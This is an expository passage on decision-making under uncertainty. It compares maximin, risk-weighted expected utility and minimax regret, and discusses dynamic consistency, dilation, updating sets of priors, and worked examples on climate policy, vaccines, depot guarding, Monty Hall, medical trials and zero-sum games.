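| Policy | Chance of drastic warming | Result if it happens | Result if it does not | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit emissions | 1 per cent | −10,000 | 0 | −100 |
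| Do not limit emissions | 5 per cent | −10,000 | 500 | −25 |

Maximin cannot choose between these policies because both have a worst result of −10,000. If a planner breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst results, the planner should not limit emissions, because 500 is better than 0. A rule that seemed to support precaution would thus lead the planner to reject limits that cut the risk of disaster by four-fifths. Rawls would not have applied maximin to this choice, because neither policy guarantees a satisfactory minimum. But a precautionary principle that applies only when a measure removes the danger completely would rarely apply to the climate.

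Expected utility also favours not limiting emissions, though only narrowly. Buchak thinks reasonable people can be more cautious than that, and proposes weighting probabilities according to a person's attitude to risk. The calculation starts from the worst result and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a reduced version of its probability. For one fairly cautious person, a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster counts as about 88 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance counts as about 97.5 per cent. The scores are then:

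- −10,000 + 0.975 × 10,000, or about −250, if society limits emissions
- −10,000 + 0.88 × 10,500, or about −760, if it does not

This person would limit emissions. They give the worse half of the possible outcomes nearly five times as much weight as the better half, but they still count the benefits of industry and would accept the risk if those benefits were large enough. Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives weight only to the worst outcome.

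Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we do not know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken should ask the passengers before driving them, but does not need their permission to repair the belts and arrive late. The same reasoning applies to climate policy, because future people cannot tell us how cautious they are. It justifies climate precautions better than maximin does, because it explains why cutting a risk from 5 to 1 per cent is valuable. However, it is unclear how much caution is reasonable. Buchak suggests that giving the worse half about five times the weight of the better half is close to the limit, but admits that this is speculative. The method also needs probabilities, so a planner who has none cannot use it.

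The legal scholar Cass Sunstein mostly criticizes precaution. As Buchak reports, he thinks the strong precautionary principle reflects a common human tendency to notice how bad a harm would be and forget how unlikely it is. But he accepts that maximin can make sense when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it. He is more hesitant when preventing the catastrophe would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large benefits.

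This restriction is sensible, but it brings probabilities back in. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 1,000. A regulator who accepts that cost is in effect judging either that the catastrophe has at least a one in 1,000 chance of happening, or that the chance might be that high and the uncertainty is itself a reason for caution. Harsanyi would add that regulators nearly always know enough to make a rough judgement of this kind. If so, Sunstein's defence covers only the few cases where they do not, or where their estimates fall on both sides of one in 1,000.

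The philosopher Martin Peterson argues that precautionary principles, once made precise, conflict with other widely accepted principles of rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) discusses this argument and counts maximin and minimax regret among the rules that express precaution. According to Buchak, her own rule satisfies the principles Peterson mentions if moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one always makes an option better. Maximin does not meet this condition, because it ranks a 1 per cent chance of disaster no better than a 5 per cent chance.

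### When every option could end in catastrophe

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that a precaution may lead to disaster too. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require preventive action, it can also be enough to forbid that action. For all anyone knows, Manson suggested, God severely punishes people who form their beliefs to avoid future harms instead of following the evidence.

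Few officials worry about that possibility, but less fanciful cases raise the same problem. Suppose a new virus has a 10 per cent chance of killing a million people if nobody is vaccinated. A vaccine would stop it, but has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a delayed side effect that would kill 1.1 million. The expected number of deaths is 100,000 without the vaccine and 11 with it. Under maximin, the health department should reject the vaccine, because 1.1 million deaths are worse than a million. If scientists lowered their estimate to 900,000 deaths, maximin would favour approving it. The decision would depend on a small change in a very uncertain number, while the enormous difference in likelihood would have no effect.

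Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic may exclude the side effect. But if the side effect had a 3 per cent chance, both catastrophes would be realistic and maximin would still rule out the vaccine. Rawls's conditions give better guidance. Neither choice guarantees an acceptable minimum, so the second condition fails and the department has no reason to use maximin. It has to compare the likelihoods instead, though it does not need exact figures. If it wants to minimise expected deaths, it should approve the vaccine as long as the deadly outbreak is more than 1.1 times as likely as the side effect.

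## Revising the choice when information arrives

A defender may learn something new between choosing a plan and facing the attack. A defender who minimises expected loss with a single prior can work out in advance how to respond to anything they might learn, and will still agree with that plan once they learn it. This property is called dynamic consistency. Free information also never makes such a defender worse off on average, provided nobody else reacts to it. Defenders who follow worst-case rules can lose both advantages.

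### A tip-off of unknown reliability

Suppose A and B are now equally valuable and C is empty, so the defender only wants the guard to be at whichever depot is attacked. The attacker has already picked a target, and the defender has good evidence that it is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. An anonymous caller is about to name one of the two depots. The caller could be an honest employee, an accomplice of the attacker or somebody guessing. The defender's set of priors therefore includes every joint distribution of the call and the target in which the target is A with probability 0.7.

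If the defender writes the guard's orders before the phone rings, the best orders are to stay at A whatever the caller says. This protects the right depot with probability 0.7. No plan guarantees more, because the call may be unrelated to the target, in which case 0.7 is the highest probability any plan can achieve. Following the caller's advice guarantees nothing, since the caller may always lie.

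Now the caller says "B". Under some priors in the set, the caller says this only when the target is A, and under others only when the target is B. Once the defender has updated every prior, the probability of A could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. Either posting might be sure to fail, so the defender tosses a coin, which guarantees 0.5. The defender would do the same if the caller said "A", and so knows before the call that the choice will be made by a coin toss.

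Reacting this way harms the defender, because a coin toss puts the guard in the right place only half the time, whatever the caller's motives. If each depot is worth 60, the average loss rises from 18 to 30. A defender who expects to react this way should therefore be willing to pay up to 12 to have the phone disconnected.

Statisticians call this widening of the probabilities dilation. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) argues that people can avoid it by ignoring the information. Replacing the set with a single neutral-looking prior is not always better, since the paper also shows that updating many such priors, including the uniform one, can lead to worse decisions than ignoring the information.

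### Whether the opponent commits before the news

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) analyses an example with the same structure, in which a bookie who wants the decision-maker to lose picks one distribution from the set. If the bookie has to pick before the information appears, the decision-maker's best strategy is to follow the plan they would make in advance. If the bookie can wait until afterwards, the best strategy is to update every prior. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that "there is no real inconsistency here", because the two strategies are best in different games.

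In the depot example, the bookie gains by waiting for the call. A guard at A is sure to fail after an "A" call only if the target is always B when the call is "A", and sure to fail after a "B" call only if the target is always B then too. Both can't be true, because the target would then always be B, and the chance of B is only 0.3. So a bookie who commits in advance can't make failure certain after both calls, but one who waits can make it certain after whichever call comes.

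So the defender should ask whether anyone can still change the target. An attacker who has tapped the phone and can still switch depots is like the bookie who waits. Against that attacker, the figure of 0.7 is useless and the defender should toss the coin. In the example, though, the attacker has already chosen and the caller is already either honest or not, so the guard should stay at A. Grünwald and Halpern point out that most decision-makers face no bookie. Planning in advance seems right for them too, because the unknown facts do not change when the news arrives.

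Ignoring information is not always the best plan. Grünwald and Halpern prove that it is the best worst-case plan if the information could be unrelated to the target, whatever the target's true probabilities are. An unrelated call would name the right depot at most 70 per cent of the time. If the defender knew that the caller was right at least 80 per cent of the time, the call could not be unrelated, and following it would have a guarantee of at least 0.8.

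The best plan may also use the information in a way that updating every prior would not. Grünwald and Halpern's example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat. The contestant may then pay a small fee to switch to the remaining door. Here is how three contestants would do:

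| Contestant | Choice | Chance of winning the car |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in advance | Always switches | 2/3 |
| Ignores the open door | Never switches | 1/3 |
| Updates every prior | Switches slightly less than half the time | About 1/2 |

The third contestant does not know which door the host opens when both hide goats. The chance that the car is behind door 1 could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the contestant hedges.

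### Updating only the least favourable prior

A defender can also reach the planned choice by updating a least favourable prior. In the tip-off example, one such prior treats the call as unrelated to the target. Updating it leaves the probability of A at 0.7, so the guard stays put. Lim and Park prove that, for both minimax loss and minimax regret, the plan stays optimal if the decision-maker updates the least favourable prior. However, there may be nobody who would believe that prior after seeing the data.

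Their example, which comes from Stoye, is a trial in which a coin toss assigns each patient to an old or a new treatment. The minimax regret plan works like a vote. Each success on the new treatment and each failure on the old one is a vote for the new treatment, and all other results are votes for the old. Suppose the trial has these results:

| Treatment | Patients | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
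| Old | 1,000 | 550 | 450 |
| New | 100 | 99 | 1 |

The new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 votes and the old one gets 550 + 1 = 551. The plan therefore selects the old treatment, which worked for 55 per cent of patients, over the new one, which worked for 99 per cent.

Lim and Park show that every least favourable prior for this problem assigns all its probability to a difference of about 2.3 percentage points between the two success rates, in one direction or the other, so no data can shift probability to a difference of another size. The trial's estimate is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. A doctor defending the plan would have to treat that result as an extremely unlikely fluke.

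The example is extreme, since a fair coin would practically never put 1,000 patients in one group and 100 in the other. Lim and Park also use a real experiment with 500 participants in Saudi Arabia. Researchers told half of the men how many other men supported women working outside the home, then offered all of them a job-matching service for their wives. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not receive it. A standard one-sided test favours giving the information, but the vote is 24 to 22 against.

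Lim and Park found 18 subgroups with this kind of disagreement. They searched many overlapping subgroups and counted results significant at the 10 per cent level, so some are probably due to chance. The plan can still conflict with a sensible reading of ordinary data.

They propose that, for each possible result, decision-makers name the set of beliefs they would actually use after seeing it, such as every effect inside a confidence interval. Decision-makers then find each action's worst loss or worst regret over that set and choose the plan with the lowest average of these worst cases across all possible results. In both examples above, the regret version with a confidence interval selects the option with the higher success rate.

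A plan chosen this way never conflicts with the later decision, but that doesn't make it a good plan. If the defender updates every prior after a tip-off, Lim and Park's criterion selects the coin toss, which guarantees 0.5. The medical decision improves because the confidence interval summarizes the trial reasonably well.

The criterion also requires a probability for each possible result. These probabilities affect the decision only when the choice after one result limits the choice after another, for example when a rule requires the same choice after several results.

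### Keeping to the plan during a game

Players can face the same conflict when a game has several stages. Aumann and Maschler's *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972) questioned the accepted view that players of zero-sum games should follow their minimax plans from stage to stage. In their main example, as Kono describes it in *Nash Equilibrium vs. Maximin Strategy* (2013), a chance event happens first and only one player sees the result. That player's best plan depends on the odds of the event, even though the player already knows how it turned out.

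The depots can show why this seems wrong. Let A be worth 60 and B 30 again, and suppose the only guard is ill on half of all nights, at random. The attacker cannot tell which nights those are. These are the average losses from two plans for the nights when the guard is well:

| Plan | Attack on A, all nights | Attack on B, all nights | Worst average on nights with a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
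| Roll the die (A two times in three, B one time in three) | 40 | 25 | 20 |

A defender who plans in advance should always send the guard to A, which limits the average loss to 30. But on an evening when the guard shows up, rolling the die limits the average loss to 20, while following the plan could lose 30. Kono reports that Aumann and Maschler wrote of their own example that "the use of the equilibrium strategies does not seem reasonable".

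Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, explains that once the game has begun, the optimal plan is still a best reply to an opponent who plays well but may no longer have the best guarantee. In Ponssard's poker example, a player who faces a raise can fold and lose exactly 1. The optimal plan is to call one time in three, which could lose 5/3 on average if the opponent raises only with high cards. Ponssard thought the plan would keep the best guarantee at every stage only in games where both players can see every earlier move.

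Davis (1974) replied in *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, observing that Aumann and Maschler had reopened questions long considered settled. The best argument for the plan is that its guarantee covers all the nights together. If the defender rolls the die whenever the guard is well, an attacker who learns this will always go to A and do 60 units of damage on the nights when nobody is there. A defender whose habits the attacker can learn should therefore keep the guard at A. If there will be only one attack and the guard is well tonight, that argument is much weaker, and a defender who cares only about the guarantee has good reason to roll the die.

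### After an opponent's mistake

Maximin can also give too little guidance during a game. Suppose an attacker can either burn down B, in which case the defender always loses 30, or break into A, which sets off an alarm. After the alarm, the defender loses nothing if they call the police and 60 if they don't. The defender's worst-case expected loss is 30 as long as they would call at least half the time. Under maximin, a defender who hears the alarm may therefore toss a coin to decide whether to call.

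Ponssard (1974), in *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form*, gives a game with the same structure. If the attacker never makes the mistake of breaking in, the defender's reply to a break-in has no effect on the average result. One fix is to assume that the attacker makes every possible mistake with at least a tiny probability. Each call to the police then lowers the average loss slightly, so the defender should always call. In the limit, as the tiny probability shrinks to zero, the guarantee is still 30.

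This repair is less decisive when the defender does not know what lies behind the mistake. In a second poker game from Ponssard, the first player's card is high one time in three. With best play, this player never raises by one unit. If they do it anyway, the second player can fold and lose 1, or call, which loses 2 against a high card and wins 1 against a low card. To keep the small raise from paying, the second player must call with a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. Ponssard compares three refinements that select one number from this range:

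| Refinement | Probability of calling |
|---|---|
| The mistake has some minimum probability with each card | 2/3 |
| The mistake costs the first player equally with either card | 5/9 |
| The same, after weighting each cost by how common the card is | 8/15 |

Harsanyi suggested the ideas behind the first two rows, and the mathematician Melvin Dresher suggested the idea behind the third. The refinements all keep the original guarantee, but they give different results because each is based on a different assumption about the mistake.

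Ponssard also shows that a call probability strictly inside the range makes sense only if the card is high two-thirds of the time after the small raise. The first player would have to make the mistake four times as often with a high card as with a low one, which is a strange assumption. If the first player is equally careless with both cards, calling breaks even on average, so the second player should always call rather than fold and lose 1. But a first player who expected this could deliberately raise by one with every high card. The second player has to judge whether the raise was a mistake, which no refinement can determine.

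### Ways to avoid the conflict

One solution, described by the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, is to predict your own later choices and plan around them. A defender who expects to toss a coin after any anonymous call should disconnect the phone. This avoids the worst result, but it means giving something up to avoid information that the defender could simply have ignored. Lim and Park's criterion is a version of the same idea, and how well it works depends on how good the predicted choices are.

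In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed that the set of priors be rectangular, meaning that it includes every combination of a possible belief about which report will arrive with a possible belief after each report. With a rectangular set, planning in advance and updating every prior lead to the same choice, as long as every prior gives each report some chance of arriving. The restriction works well if the defender judges each kind of report separately, for example by putting the chance of A between 80 and 90 per cent after an "A" call and between 30 and 60 per cent after a "B" call.

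The tip-off set is not rectangular, because it excludes the case in which both calls always mean B. Grünwald and Halpern show that making it rectangular would require adding every possible distribution. The defender would then lose the evidence that A is the target with probability 0.7, and the best advance plan would be a coin toss. This would remove the conflict between the advance plan and the later choice, but only by making the plan as bad as the later choice.

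Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, objects that updating every prior can introduce beliefs the decision-maker never held. Suppose a study will reveal whether a policy's effect in one population is 2 or −2, with equal probability. The effect elsewhere may differ by up to 1, but the government believes that these differences average out to zero. Before the study, the expected effect elsewhere is zero. After the study, the worst expected effect is 1 if the result is 2, and −3 if the result is −2, which average −1. But combining these two worst cases assumes an average difference of −1, which contradicts the government's belief that the average is zero. Lim recommends updating every prior only when recombining the updated beliefs never produces a belief outside the original set.

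Rectangular sets may not be available in every game either. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) gives a game in which a rectangular set restores consistency, then extends the game so that this approach fails, even though the players remember everything they have seen and done.

The remaining option is to commit to the advance plan, for example with written orders that the guard cannot change. This keeps the guarantee of 0.7, but it can bind a doctor to the treatment that worked for 55 per cent of patients. Orders may be out of date as soon as someone brings evidence that their author did not foresee. The defender can reduce this risk by committing only for the kinds of report that the plan covers. The orders could require the guard to ignore anonymous calls but let the defender move the guard after a verified report, such as a photograph of the attacker unloading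 petrol outside B.
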